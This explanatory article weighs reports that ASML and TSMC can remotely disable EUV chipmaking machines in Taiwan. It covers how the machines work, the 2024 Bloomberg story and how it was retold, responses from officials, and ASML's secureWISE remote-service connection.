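# Reports that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable EUV lithography machines

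## EUV machines and what it means to disable one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the patterns of computer chips with light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes the machines. Its largest EUV customer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines if China invades. The Taipei Times (2024) also printed the story, including the phrase "kill switch". Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "disable" means, and that depends on how the machines work.

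### How an EUV machine prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, the factory, or fab, makes each layer by depositing a film of material on the wafer, coating it with a light-sensitive substance called photoresist, projecting a pattern onto the coating, baking and developing it, and etching away the unwanted material. A wafer can take up to six months to pass through the hundreds of steps. Lithography is the step that projects the pattern, and it determines how small the chip's features can be.

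The limit follows a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light. k₁ covers everything else in the optics and the process. Older DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres or longer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the shortest DUV wavelength. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and prints features as small as 13 nanometres, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. Newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and print features as small as 8 nanometres with nearly the same k₁. Fabs use EUV machines only for the finest layers and print the rest with DUV machines.

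As ASML describes it, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through the EUV light source at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger pulse then vaporises it at about 500,000 kelvin into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that emits EUV light. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second. In the plasma each tin atom can lose as many as 13 electrons, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and some of the tin flies off as debris. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it onward. The debris would soon ruin this mirror without a flow of gas that turns stray tin into compounds and carries them away.

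Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The whole path from source to wafer must therefore be in a near-vacuum, and mirrors must replace lenses, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains. No single layer of any material reflects enough of the light. Each mirror therefore has many very thin alternating layers whose reflections reinforce one another, as Paul van Gerven describes in his account of the machine. The mirrors, which only the German firm Zeiss can make, also have to be extraordinarily smooth. Bloomberg reporters Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc write in their book on ASML that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre tall.

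The mirrors carry the light to the mask, a reflective plate that bears the pattern of one layer. More mirrors then shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. A single exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, according to *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, ASML's product page for one of the standard models. The wafer is 300 millimetres across, so one layer takes dozens of exposures. Moving stages position the mask and the wafer. In the High-NA machines, magnets hold the stages up without friction and lasers track their position to within picometres (thousandths of a nanometre), according to *The High-NA EUV Lithography* (Lo Magro, 2026). The newest standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds.

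Each layer must also line up with the one beneath it, and the accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. The machine measures every wafer and adjusts its optics and stages to match, while separate instruments check the printed result and send back corrections. All of this runs on software, most of it ASML's own. ASML says its machines could not print the features of advanced chips without this software. A machine can therefore be intact and running but produce only scrap because its settings have drifted or its software is missing.

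### One maker and one main owner

An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs some 180 tonnes, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). It has about 100,000 components and travels in parts on several planes. In 2024 it cost more than 200 million euros. A High-NA machine costs around $400 million, roughly double the price of a standard one, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026).

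The standard machine matters most for Taiwan. Only ten High-NA machines were operating worldwide by September 2026, at four customers (Huang, 2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*). TSMC does not plan to use them even for a manufacturing process it has scheduled for about 2029.

Press figures for how many EUV machines TSMC owns are uncertain. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) compiles the company's own figures, which show that it held 42 per cent of the world's installed machines in 2019 and 56 per cent in 2023. *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives 130 machines for mid-2024 and estimates that the total has since grown to around 200. That estimate may be high. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Tom's Hardware), citing Bloomberg, reports that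 an internal ASML presentation counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide in 2026 and another 26 in retirement. If TSMC's share had stayed at 56 per cent, it would now own about 176. Not all of these are in Taiwan, since TSMC is also building fabs abroad, but the island has more EUV machines than any other place. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"; Baazil and Koc, 2025) puts the number there at more than a hundred.

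China officially has no EUV machines. The Netherlands has blocked their sale to Chinese customers since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought one, but it never left the Netherlands. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, and the US government has published no evidence. ASML argues that the machines depend on its constant servicing, so one could hardly run anywhere without the company knowing.

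The most advanced AI chips depend on EUV machines because nothing else in current use can replace them for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines by printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer, but this method is costly, raises the share of defective chips and becomes less competitive with each finer generation.

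### Four things that "disable" can mean

The mildest way to disable an EUV machine is a stop command, an instruction sent over a network that halts the machine while it is running. This requires a connection that works when the command is sent, a machine that accepts such commands from outside, and a sender with the authority to give them. The command would act within seconds or minutes. Baazil and Koc report that ASML employees told Dutch officials it was possible to bring the machine to a standstill remotely, which fits this meaning of "disable" most closely. But a standstill does no lasting harm in itself. Unless something else prevents it, staff in the fab can restart the machine and disconnect it from all outside networks (an air gap) so that nobody outside can stop it again. If the air gap is already in place when the command is sent, the command won't reach the machine.

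A lockout stops the machine's own software from running until someone with the right credentials unlocks it. Somebody must have built the mechanism for this into the software beforehand. A message over the network could trigger the lockout, which would then take effect as fast as a stop command. Programmers can also write software that locks without a message, either when an expected signal fails to arrive or when a licence to run expires because the maker has not renewed it. That kind of lockout would work even on a machine isolated from the network, after a delay of hours to months, and disconnecting the machine might trigger it.

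Someone with the credentials could easily reverse a lockout. Anyone else would have to alter or replace the software, and how hard that would be depends on where the checks are and how well ASML has protected them. A remote command could also erase software or calibration data. (Calibration means measuring a machine's errors and correcting its settings so that it prints within tolerance.) The hardware would be undamaged, but the machine would be unusable until someone restored the data from a copy or took all the measurements again.

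ASML can disable a machine by withdrawing support, which requires neither a connection nor a hidden mechanism. It stops supplying parts, engineers, software and advice, and the machine degrades. ASML has a great deal of control over the necessary parts and people; its *Our business strategy* describes engineers whose job is to keep customers' machines running around the clock. This is the slowest way to disable a machine, but it is unclear how long it would take. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, which could mean days or months. TSMC's engineers do some of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts, so a fab that kept its staff and stores would presumably last longer than one that lost them. ASML can reverse the process by resuming supply, at least until neglect has damaged the machine, while the holder would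 have to find the parts and skill elsewhere.

Physical destruction requires people on site, or weapons that can reach the fab. Baazil and Koc write that ideas circulated in the Pentagon for blowing up TSMC in the event of an invasion. Explosives may be unnecessary, because even slight contamination damages the optics. People already inside could wreck a machine in minutes, though a hundred machines in several fabs would take longer. An invader could not repair the damage, because the critical parts come from ASML and its suppliers. Even with ASML's full help, the loss would last for years. According to TrendForce, ASML aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026. At that rate, replacing a hundred would take more than a year and a half of its entire output.

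These methods can work together. A stop command might give people on site the hours they need to disable the machines more permanently. ASML would probably withdraw support after an invasion even if no one had planned it, because the Dutch government, which bars it from selling EUV machines to China, would be very unlikely to let it service them for China. A remote shutdown would then matter mainly until wear and missing parts stopped the machines anyway. A stop command or a lockout adds little if that takes a few weeks, but could add a lot if it takes a year or more.

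### What to ask of the evidence

The evidence on the claim ranges from anonymous testimony to engineering data to what has happened to machines in other industries. Four questions help in weighing each piece.

1. Is there a channel? The internal presentation that Tom's Hardware describes states that EUV machines communicate continuously with ASML, which can thereby detect interruptions and abnormal activity. That is telemetry, operating data that a machine sends to its maker or owner. A line that carries data out to Veldhoven need not accept commands coming back, so proof of telemetry is at most half a proof of a stop command.

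2. Who can use it? Bloomberg's report named both ASML and TSMC, and the difference matters. ASML's staff in the Netherlands would be out of an invader's reach and subject to Dutch law. TSMC's engineers have access to the machines from inside the fab and need no line to Europe, but they might be under fire, under arrest or on an evacuation flight when the moment came.

3. Does the effect outlast disconnection? An invader who expects a remote shutdown will want to isolate the machines as early as possible, and the fighting may cut Taiwan's links to the outside world before anyone has decided to send a command. A stop command is then worthless if it has not already gone out. A lockout may hold.

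4. Can the holder of the machine undo it? The answer turns on what the holder has captured besides the machine: trained staff, spare parts, passwords, copies of the software. Gilli and colleagues argue that possession of an EUV machine does not bring with it the maintenance skills and supplier relationships that competitive production requires. That tells strongly against an invader who has only the hardware, and rather less against one who has kept TSMC's engineers at their posts.

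## What has been reported, and what ASML, TSMC and officials have said

Nearly all public information about ASML's ability to disable EUV machines remotely goes back to one Bloomberg story. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) is time-stamped 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan swore in a new president, Lai Ching-te. Baazil and Koc reported the story with a colleague, Jordan Robertson, and TechCentral, a South African news site, reprinted it under their names. People often date the story to 2025, perhaps because Baazil and Koc repeated the claim in their book that year.

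### What Bloomberg's sources told it

Six claims in the story matter here, and the reporters did not attribute them all to the same people.

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter", number not stated |
| US officials have privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two people |
| ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely | Two other people |
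| The Netherlands has simulated an invasion | The two people who described ASML's reassurance |
| ASML can force a shutdown remotely as part of servicing and updates | "The people", number not stated |
| The machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people", number not stated |

Bloomberg therefore had at least four sources. The reporters did not say where any of them worked, or whether any had operated or serviced an EUV machine.

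The account of ASML's meeting with the Dutch government is good evidence that ASML told officials something of this kind, but weaker evidence that the machines can be disabled remotely, because the sources were repeating what the company had said. ASML's representatives may have simplified, and they had a commercial reason to reassure officials. That year the Netherlands had also begun to halt exports of ASML's next-best machines to China, which the company expected to affect up to 15 per cent of its Chinese sales. Officials who feared for the machines in Taiwan might have started to ask whether ASML should keep supplying its biggest EUV customer there. But ASML needs the Dutch government for its export licences, and inventing an ability that officials could ask to see would have been reckless. Most likely ASML's people believed that they could do something to the machines remotely, though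 it is much less clear what.

The story does not explain how the shutdown would work. The reporters write that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates and that "as part of that" ASML can force it off remotely, which "would act as a kill switch". This could mean that an engineer who logs in to service a machine can also halt it (a stop command), or that ASML could send an update that keeps the machine from running (a lockout). The words "would act as" suggest an ordinary service function that someone could use for another purpose, rather than something ASML built with a war in mind, but three words of a reporter's paraphrase are weak evidence for that. The story also does not say whether the machine would stay off after someone disconnected it, or whether TSMC's engineers could start it again.

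The reporters give almost no evidence that TSMC can disable the machines too, mentioning only the access TSMC has under its joint service contracts. But the claim needs little evidence, because any factory can switch off its own equipment. It would be more useful to know whether TSMC could disable the machines in a way that Chinese engineers, or TSMC's own engineers under Chinese orders, could not undo.

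If the machines soon fail without spare parts, as claimed, there is little need for a remote shutdown. Evertiq's *ASML*, a trade news item on the story, similarly said that the machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion.

It is also unclear why the sources talked, because Bloomberg did not disclose their motives. The story gave China years to plan for disconnecting the machines, which could make sabotage less effective, but the ability can deter China only if China knows about it. heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*, a German report on the story, interpreted its publication as a warning to Beijing. If that is right, the sources had a reason to overstate how certain the ability was, though they may have had other motives.

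### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets soon repeated the story, many with changes. DatacenterDynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly "installed a kill switch" in an EUV machine it had sold to TSMC, and was believed to have done so during routine servicing. Asia Business Daily's *ASML to Remotely Halt Semiconductor Equipment if China Invades Taiwan* described a "remote shutdown device". Bloomberg had not reported a device or an installation. The difference matters because anyone who captured a machine could have an engineer look for an added part and take it out, but a function in the software that runs the machine would be much harder to remove.

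Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* limited the claim to High-NA machines, though Bloomberg had written about the whole EUV line. Zafar's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* reported that only Intel had access to High-NA machines at the time. If both articles were right, TSMC had no machine in Taiwan that ASML could remotely disable.

Zafar and heise both wrote that ASML had reassured the US government. Bloomberg's sources described American worries, but they reported a reassurance only to the Dutch government. The error matters to the question of who could order a shutdown, because a promise to Washington would suggest that the United States expects ASML to act at its request. Capital Brief's *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* made a similar error, reporting that US officials took their concerns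 directly to ASML and TSMC.

Its headline also changed "can" to "will". Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* began with the words "plans are in place", and Evertiq's headline made the claim in the first person, as if ASML were speaking, although the company had said nothing in public. A plan requires more than the ability to act, because someone must have decided when to act and who gives the order, and Bloomberg reported neither decision.

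In TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), the writer guessed at the unexplained mechanism. He or she noted that ASML's software controls every lithography system and runs to millions of lines of code, and thought it "not unlikely" that the code contained a kill switch. The OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, goes further and calls the shutdown an "AI-enabled capability". Software wrote that entry, and nothing in Bloomberg's story supports the description.

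All these outlets relied on Bloomberg for the claim itself, so the number of articles repeating it isn't further evidence for it. ASML declined to comment when TNW asked about the claim. The Register, in *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), also got no comment on a kill switch, though ASML confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

### What TSMC's chairman told CNN

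TSMC and ASML both declined to comment on Bloomberg's story. The story ended with an older remark by TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". The reporters presented this as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order.

CNN broadcast the interview with Liu on 31 July 2022, according to the transcript of *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), and the Taipei Times (2022) covered it two days later. Bloomberg later placed the interview in September, and the Taipei Times changed that to September 2023 when it reprinted Bloomberg's story. A CNBC report on NBC Bay Area's website called the interview undated. Liu spoke almost two years before Bloomberg's report, so he was not responding to it.

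The transcript also contains the explanation that Bloomberg left out. Fareed Zakaria, the host, had asked whether TSMC's importance might tempt China to seize it. Liu answered that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories need a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. He listed what comes through it: materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". (CNN's hurried transcript has "real time correction", but van Gerven, in *TSMC chairman*, quotes the phrase as "real-time connection", which makes better sense.)

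Liu was describing the withdrawal of support from whole fabs, which contain many other kinds of equipment and use up chemicals every day, so his words don't indicate how long an EUV machine would last by itself. He gave no timeframe. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW (2024) reported him as saying that the fabs would be paralysed "immediately", but that word is not in the transcript. Software diagnosis is the only item on his list that involves a data link, and telemetry is enough for it.

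Liu had good reason to stress how useless a captured fab would be. DatacenterDynamics recalled that the Chinese economist Chen Wenling had argued in May 2022 that China should "seize TSMC" if the West imposed Russia-style sanctions on it. When CNN broadcast the interview, Beijing was also threatening a forceful response to an expected visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House. Liu told Zakaria that an interruption at TSMC would throw China's economy into turmoil too and that people would "think twice". He was openly trying to deter China. That does not make him wrong, since he knew better than almost anyone what his fabs consumed, but it would have encouraged him to leave out anything that might help a captured fab keep running, even poorly, such as the spare parts already in its stores. His interview appears to be the closest TSMC's leadership has come to a public statement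 on the subject.

### The minister's answer in Taipei

Two days after Bloomberg's story, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Wu replied that with today's manufacturing technology "it can be done", according to Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He added that in any industry, people can remotely control and stop a machine that is online.

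Wu's answer is a general claim about networked machinery that applies as much to a bottling plant as to an EUV machine. It depends on a condition, and outsiders don't know whether TSMC's EUV machines meet it. Nothing Bloomberg quoted from him suggests that ASML or TSMC had briefed him, or that he was talking about a mechanism he had seen. He also didn't claim that a machine would stay off after someone had stopped it.

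Wu may have been talking about TSMC's own systems rather than ASML. He spoke of "smart manufacturing technology", which usually refers to the automation a factory's owner uses to run its equipment. If he meant that, he was saying that TSMC could halt its machines from a control room, which hardly anyone would dispute. Halting them this way would be of limited use once an invader held the control room.

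Wu's government had taken office three days earlier, and China stepped up military exercises around the island on the day he spoke. Saying that the machines could not be stopped would have given up a possible deterrent at a bad time, and a general yes had no downside for him. His is the only on-the-record answer from a minister that directly addresses the report, but for these reasons it adds very little to what Bloomberg's anonymous sources had said.

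### The Dutch government and its simulations

The Dutch trade ministry also declined to comment in May 2024, and Dutch ministers have since given similar replies to related questions. In October 2024 the trade minister, Klever (2024), answered questions in parliament about whether China had threatened to close its market to ASML by saying that the cabinet could not discuss confidential diplomatic conversations. *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* ("Answers to questions from the member Hoogeveen"; Sjoerdsma, 2026) addresses the American suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China. In it Sjoerdsma, by then the trade minister, wrote that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries, or judge what a company has said.

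The Dutch government always gives this answer, so giving it about a kill switch reveals nothing. But in the same letter, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the authorities saw no grounds for enforcement at the time, which came close to saying that the cabinet had no reason to believe the American suspicion. The government can therefore reassure people when it wants to, but it may not want to here. Confirming the claim would give ASML's customers a reason to worry about a foreign government's control over their machines, and it would invite a quarrel with Beijing. Denying it would unsettle Washington, whose worries had helped to start the discussion.

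The reported simulations are the only sign of what the Dutch government did with ASML's reassurance. Bloomberg's sources said the Netherlands had run them to assess the risks of an invasion. DatacenterDynamics wrongly reported that ASML ran them. Baazil and Koc add in their book that the kill switch is part of the war simulations of the governments involved. They do not say when the exercises took place, who took part or how they ended.

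If the book is right, officials took the ability seriously enough to plan around it. But players in a war game normally accept the weapon capabilities described in their briefing papers and work out what follows. An exercise in The Hague could show when a minister would have to give the order, or how quickly Taiwan's communications might fail. It could not show that the order would work unless it included a trial on an actual machine, and neither Bloomberg nor the book reports such a trial.

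### Beijing's reaction

On 15 May 2024, six days before Bloomberg's story appeared, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, complained that anti-China forces in the United States kept talking of blowing up TSMC, wrecking its equipment or "remotely paralysing" it. Ni Hao and Li Xuanmin (2024) quoted him in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in their report on Bloomberg's story. Talk of a remote shutdown therefore predated the story, which linked it to a specific company and meeting.

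Chen did not say whether anyone could remotely disable the machines. He cited the talk of doing so as proof that Washington would sacrifice Taiwan for its own ends, an argument aimed at Taiwanese readers that does not depend on whether the ability exists.

The commentators Ni and Li interviewed were more willing to believe it. Luo Guozhao, the founder of a technology company, told them it would not be very hard to disable a lithography machine remotely. He said the makers of many kinds of equipment use network connections to send upgrades and collect data for diagnosing faults, and in an extreme case could use the same connections to do damage. He added that people in the industry know this well but keep quiet because it harms a company's image. Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, warned that if customers lost trust in ASML, TSMC and the United States, each country would build its own supply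 chain, at higher cost and less efficiently.

Luo's account is technically plausible, but like Wu, he was reasoning from machines in general, and he did not claim to know ASML's. He was also speaking to a newspaper whose government wants Chinese firms to replace foreign equipment, and the belief that foreign suppliers can switch off a factory supports that goal. His remarks do explain well why ASML might keep silent about such a function if it had one.

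### The 2025 book

Baazil and Koc returned to the claim in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, where they say they discovered what ASML employees had told Dutch officials. They add that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed that the "kill switch" exists, and suggest he may have hoped to deter China. They also mention plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers so that nobody could put them to work.

Most of this passage repeats the Bloomberg story. Baazil and Koc are two of the three reporters who wrote that story, and the discovery they describe is the one they published there. In its blurb for the book, their publisher says that much of what the public knows about the struggle over ASML's machine came out through them. The minister is almost certainly Wu, who was answering a lawmaker's question about their report, so his answer doesn't add a new witness. He said that people can stop a machine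 remotely if it is online, but the book presents this as confirmation that a particular kill switch exists.

The book somewhat strengthens the evidence for the meeting. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, whom they know but do not name, and went back to their most senior sources for the book. They write that important revelations always rest on several sources with direct knowledge, from more than one side. If they followed that rule here, someone besides the Dutch officials, quite possibly at ASML, also described the conversation. They repeated the story after more than another year in which a source could have told them it was wrong.

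Their wording is also a little more exact than it was in 2024. The Bloomberg story said "disable", while the book describes a standstill, which a simple stop command could produce. If the officials were also told of a standstill, they may have been reassured by something that staff in the fab could soon reverse. The evacuation plans fit this reading, because a government that expected the machines to stay disabled would have less reason to worry about who was left to run them. The plans are not conclusive, though, since skilled engineers would be valuable to China with or without the machines.

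### What ASML has said

ASML did not cooperate with the book. On 20 November 2025 it published a reply, *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), saying it had warned the authors before publication that statements in the book were "highly inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". In the reply, ASML specifically denied that it had offered to act on behalf of any government and that it had knowingly broken agreements with governments, but it did not specifically deny the kill switch.

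According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, Baazil and Koc alleged in their book that ASML had broken a gentlemen's agreement to limit its sales of DUV machines to China and had then offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" there. For a company with large sales in China, those allegations are much more dangerous than the kill switch claim, which may be why ASML responded to them and not to the rest.

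ASML's denial that it ever offered to act on a government's behalf presumably covers offers to shut down TSMC's machines. Bloomberg and the book both report that ASML told officials it could shut the machines down, but neither reports that it offered to, so the denial and the claim can both be true.

ASML did not deny that it can disable its machines remotely when Bloomberg asked for comment in 2024, when other outlets asked that week, or in its statement on the book. This is slight evidence for the claim, since a company would want to correct a false report that it could switch off its customers' factories. But ASML might stay silent even if the claim were false, because by denying it publicly, ASML would contradict whatever it had told the Dutch government and tell China that captured machines were safe to use. If the claim is true, silence is the best policy, because ASML could presumably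 also disable Intel's machines, and Intel did not buy them on that understanding.

The company also prefers to leave such decisions to others. ASML (2025) told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur in writing that national security is the responsibility of governments. It was explaining why a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should fall under export controls, but the same attitude would suit a company that has told its government what is technically possible and does not want to decide whether to do it.

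ASML said more in 2026, when it had to defend itself against the suspicion that one of its machines had reached China. *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* reports that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told an interviewer some weeks before that story broke that the company tracks every EUV machine it has ever shipped, and that each one is either running at a customer that ASML monitors or has come back to the company in pieces. In June the company added that it notices any "loss of connectivity" among its EUV machines, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026).

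In 2024 ASML's close connection to its customers' machines was an embarrassment, but by 2026 it was the company's best defence, so ASML had every reason to make its oversight sound complete. These statements are still the most useful ASML has made in public on the subject, because they are specific and bear its name. In them, ASML says it knows where its machines are and when one stops communicating, but it does not say it can stop one.

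## The data connection between an EUV machine and ASML

ASML gave its fullest account of its data link to the machines during a dispute over American suspicions that one had reached China. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and ASML's leaders discussed the suspicions at several meetings. After one of them, in April 2026, ASML drew up a presentation on the machines' whereabouts, according to TechSpot. The company titled it "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" and gave it to US officials. Bloomberg saw a copy and made the dispute public on 19 June.

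### The dispute over a machine in China

Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of bad faith and said it had exported equipment to China that was specific to EUV machines, including systems for transporting them. They would not show Bloomberg any evidence and did not claim to have proof of a working machine there. ASML told Reuters that it had not shipped China an EUV machine, or any component or equipment "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). That wording does not cover equipment that ASML also uses for other machines, so the two sides may have been describing the same shipments. The Dutch foreign ministry replied only that such exports need a licence and that it enforces the rules very strictly. The US government had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence, as Gore-Langton noted, and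 ASML now had to prove that it had not made the exports.

ASML badly needed the US government to believe it. In April the United States had also proposed a law requiring its allies to match its export controls, and the proposal named ASML's equipment.

In the document, ASML wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" among the 314 machines in use, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help because of the special handling involved. Tom's Hardware paraphrased the first point by saying that the machines "continuously communicate" with ASML, which is a stronger claim than the words Bloomberg quoted. To detect a lost connection, ASML needs only a computer that raises an alarm when a machine misses a scheduled report. Detection could take a minute or a day, depending on how often the machines report.

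The second argument is consistent with the company's web page *Customer support*, where ASML offers to relocate machines using its own engineers and rented tooling. But this does not rule out others doing the job, especially if they are willing to risk damaging the machine.

ASML's claim that it notices when a machine stops sending data is credible despite the company's motive to exaggerate, because Intel runs EUV machines in the United States and officials could have asked Intel. An ASML engineer had also described similar monitoring to the industry six months earlier. But the monitoring covers only machines that are supposed to be connected. The 26 retired machines presumably send no data, so ASML has to account for them in some other way. A machine built by Chinese engineers would never have been on ASML's network. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers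 had built a prototype in China.

The paper ASML circulated in Washington apparently didn't claim that its machines lock when they lose contact with the company, since none of the press accounts includes such a claim. It would have been the most reassuring argument for Washington, because a stolen machine that locked would be useless to China. The omission is slight evidence against an automatic lockout, but ASML must have known that the paper could leak and that its customers would read it too.

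### From the machine to Veldhoven

ASML began looking for a way to connect to its customers' machines in 1999 and introduced one, secureWISE, in 2005 or 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, SEMI's profile of an ASML employee who worked on it. SEMI is the chip equipment industry's trade association. secureWISE now belongs to PDF Solutions, an American software company. Gerhardt (2025), an ASML engineer, wrote in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, slides for that company's users' conference, that secureWISE supports all of ASML's equipment. The slides and PDF Solutions' own descriptions give the data's path in some detail.

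1. The machine's computers keep logs of its condition and performance.
2. The fab's internal network carries the logs to a secureWISE server inside the fab. TSMC uses firewalls to control traffic between machines and between fabs, so the logs presumably have to pass through at least one.
3. The server checks who is asking for access and what that person may do, and it keeps a record of what they did. It also scans every file for viruses, whether the file is a log on its way out or a software update on its way in, according to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing*.
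4. An encrypted tunnel links the server to serviceNET, a private network that only subscribers can enter.
5. A second link runs from serviceNET to ASML. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* advertises a scheduling program that lets a maker collect logs every day from all its machines worldwide, with nobody at the keyboard.

PDF Solutions does not name TSMC as a user, but TSMC's fabs are very probably on the network. The company's *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks* reports more than 300 connected fabs. According to its *secureWISE Data Sheet*, these include nearly all production fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size EUV machines print on.

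Neither ASML nor TSMC owns the middle of this path. The system's designers meant it to be neutral, since chipmakers and equipment makers each had reasons to distrust a connection set up by the other. PDF Solutions, an American company, also maintains the servers inside the fabs. A command from ASML to a machine in Taiwan would therefore pass through PDF Solutions' system, and the company could presumably block it. serviceNET is separate from the public internet, but its encrypted tunnel out of Taiwan still has to run through an undersea cable or a satellite.

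### What ASML can do over the connection

Gerhardt's slides list the ways ASML uses secureWISE. Two ASML job advertisements, *Customer Connectivity Architect* and *Service manager Customer Connectivity* (2025), add some details. The table shows what these documents establish about the four things a maker might do remotely.

| Action | What ASML's documents establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
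| Reading telemetry | ASML downloads files on a schedule or on demand, and monitors performance automatically | How often each machine reports |
| Logging in for diagnosis | An engineer can view a machine's screen remotely, and can control it if an operator approves | Whether TSMC allows this on its EUV machines |
| Installing software | The connection carries software updates to customers | Whether ASML can install an update without the fab's staff |
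| Sending a command | ASML can "send authorized commands to equipment" | Whether any of the commands halts a machine, and who authorises them |

An EUV machine certainly sends telemetry to ASML. The data probably concerns the condition of the machine more than the chips it prints, since the Taipei Times reports that ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data.

An ASML engineer who remotely controls a machine's screen can presumably do most of what an operator beside it can, including stopping it. But the engineer needs an operator's approval. A TSMC operator who wants the machine stopped can stop it without ASML's help, and an operator under Chinese orders would refuse approval. Screen control therefore adds almost nothing to what TSMC could do alone.

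The commands hint more strongly at a remote stop. Gerhardt listed them separately from screen control, and he noted the need for an operator's approval beside screen control but not beside commands. If ASML can send commands without the fab approving each one, it has most of what it needs to stop a machine remotely. But the slide is terse, and "authorized" could mean that the fab has given its permission. The commands may also be harmless, such as an instruction to run a test. The only sources for a command that halts an EUV machine are still the anonymous people Bloomberg cited, whose account TechCentral reprinted.

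Even so, these documents establish that ASML uses the connection to send commands to machines as well as to read data from them, which telemetry alone could not show. Going from those commands to one that stops a machine is a small technical step, but it is not known whether ASML has taken it.

A software update could do more lasting harm than a command because it stays in the machine after the connection ends. In its 2025 annual report, ASML warns investors that malware could accidentally pass from the company to its customers' systems and disrupt their operations. It describes this as a risk to ASML, which could face lawsuits and lose customers. The report's cybersecurity passages do not mention any way to shut off a customer's machine deliberately. A company would be unlikely to publicize one there, though investors might reasonably consider it a risk.

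### The fab's control over access

Some people in the industry doubt that a maker can easily access a machine in a fab remotely. They discussed Bloomberg's story in a SemiWiki forum thread that opens with Nenni's post, *ASML, TSMC have means to deactivate chip machines if China invades Taiwan*. One commenter wrote that equipment makers have no remote access to an installed machine unless the fab explicitly authorises it. Another wrote that fabs keep their networks behind firewalls and that TSMC had added controls after a virus attack. A third thought the story more plausible, arguing that makers of such expensive machines normally receive live telemetry and that their support software usually includes a function to reset the machine or power it down.

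The posts are unsigned, and none of the writers said they had worked on an EUV machine. But the first commenter's claim is consistent with PDF Solutions' description of its server, which lets a fab's administrators control and audit access to each machine. It is also compatible with ASML's round-the-clock monitoring, because a fab can give standing permission. TSMC may have agreed years ago to let ASML collect logs from its EUV machines, in which case nobody has to approve each transfer.

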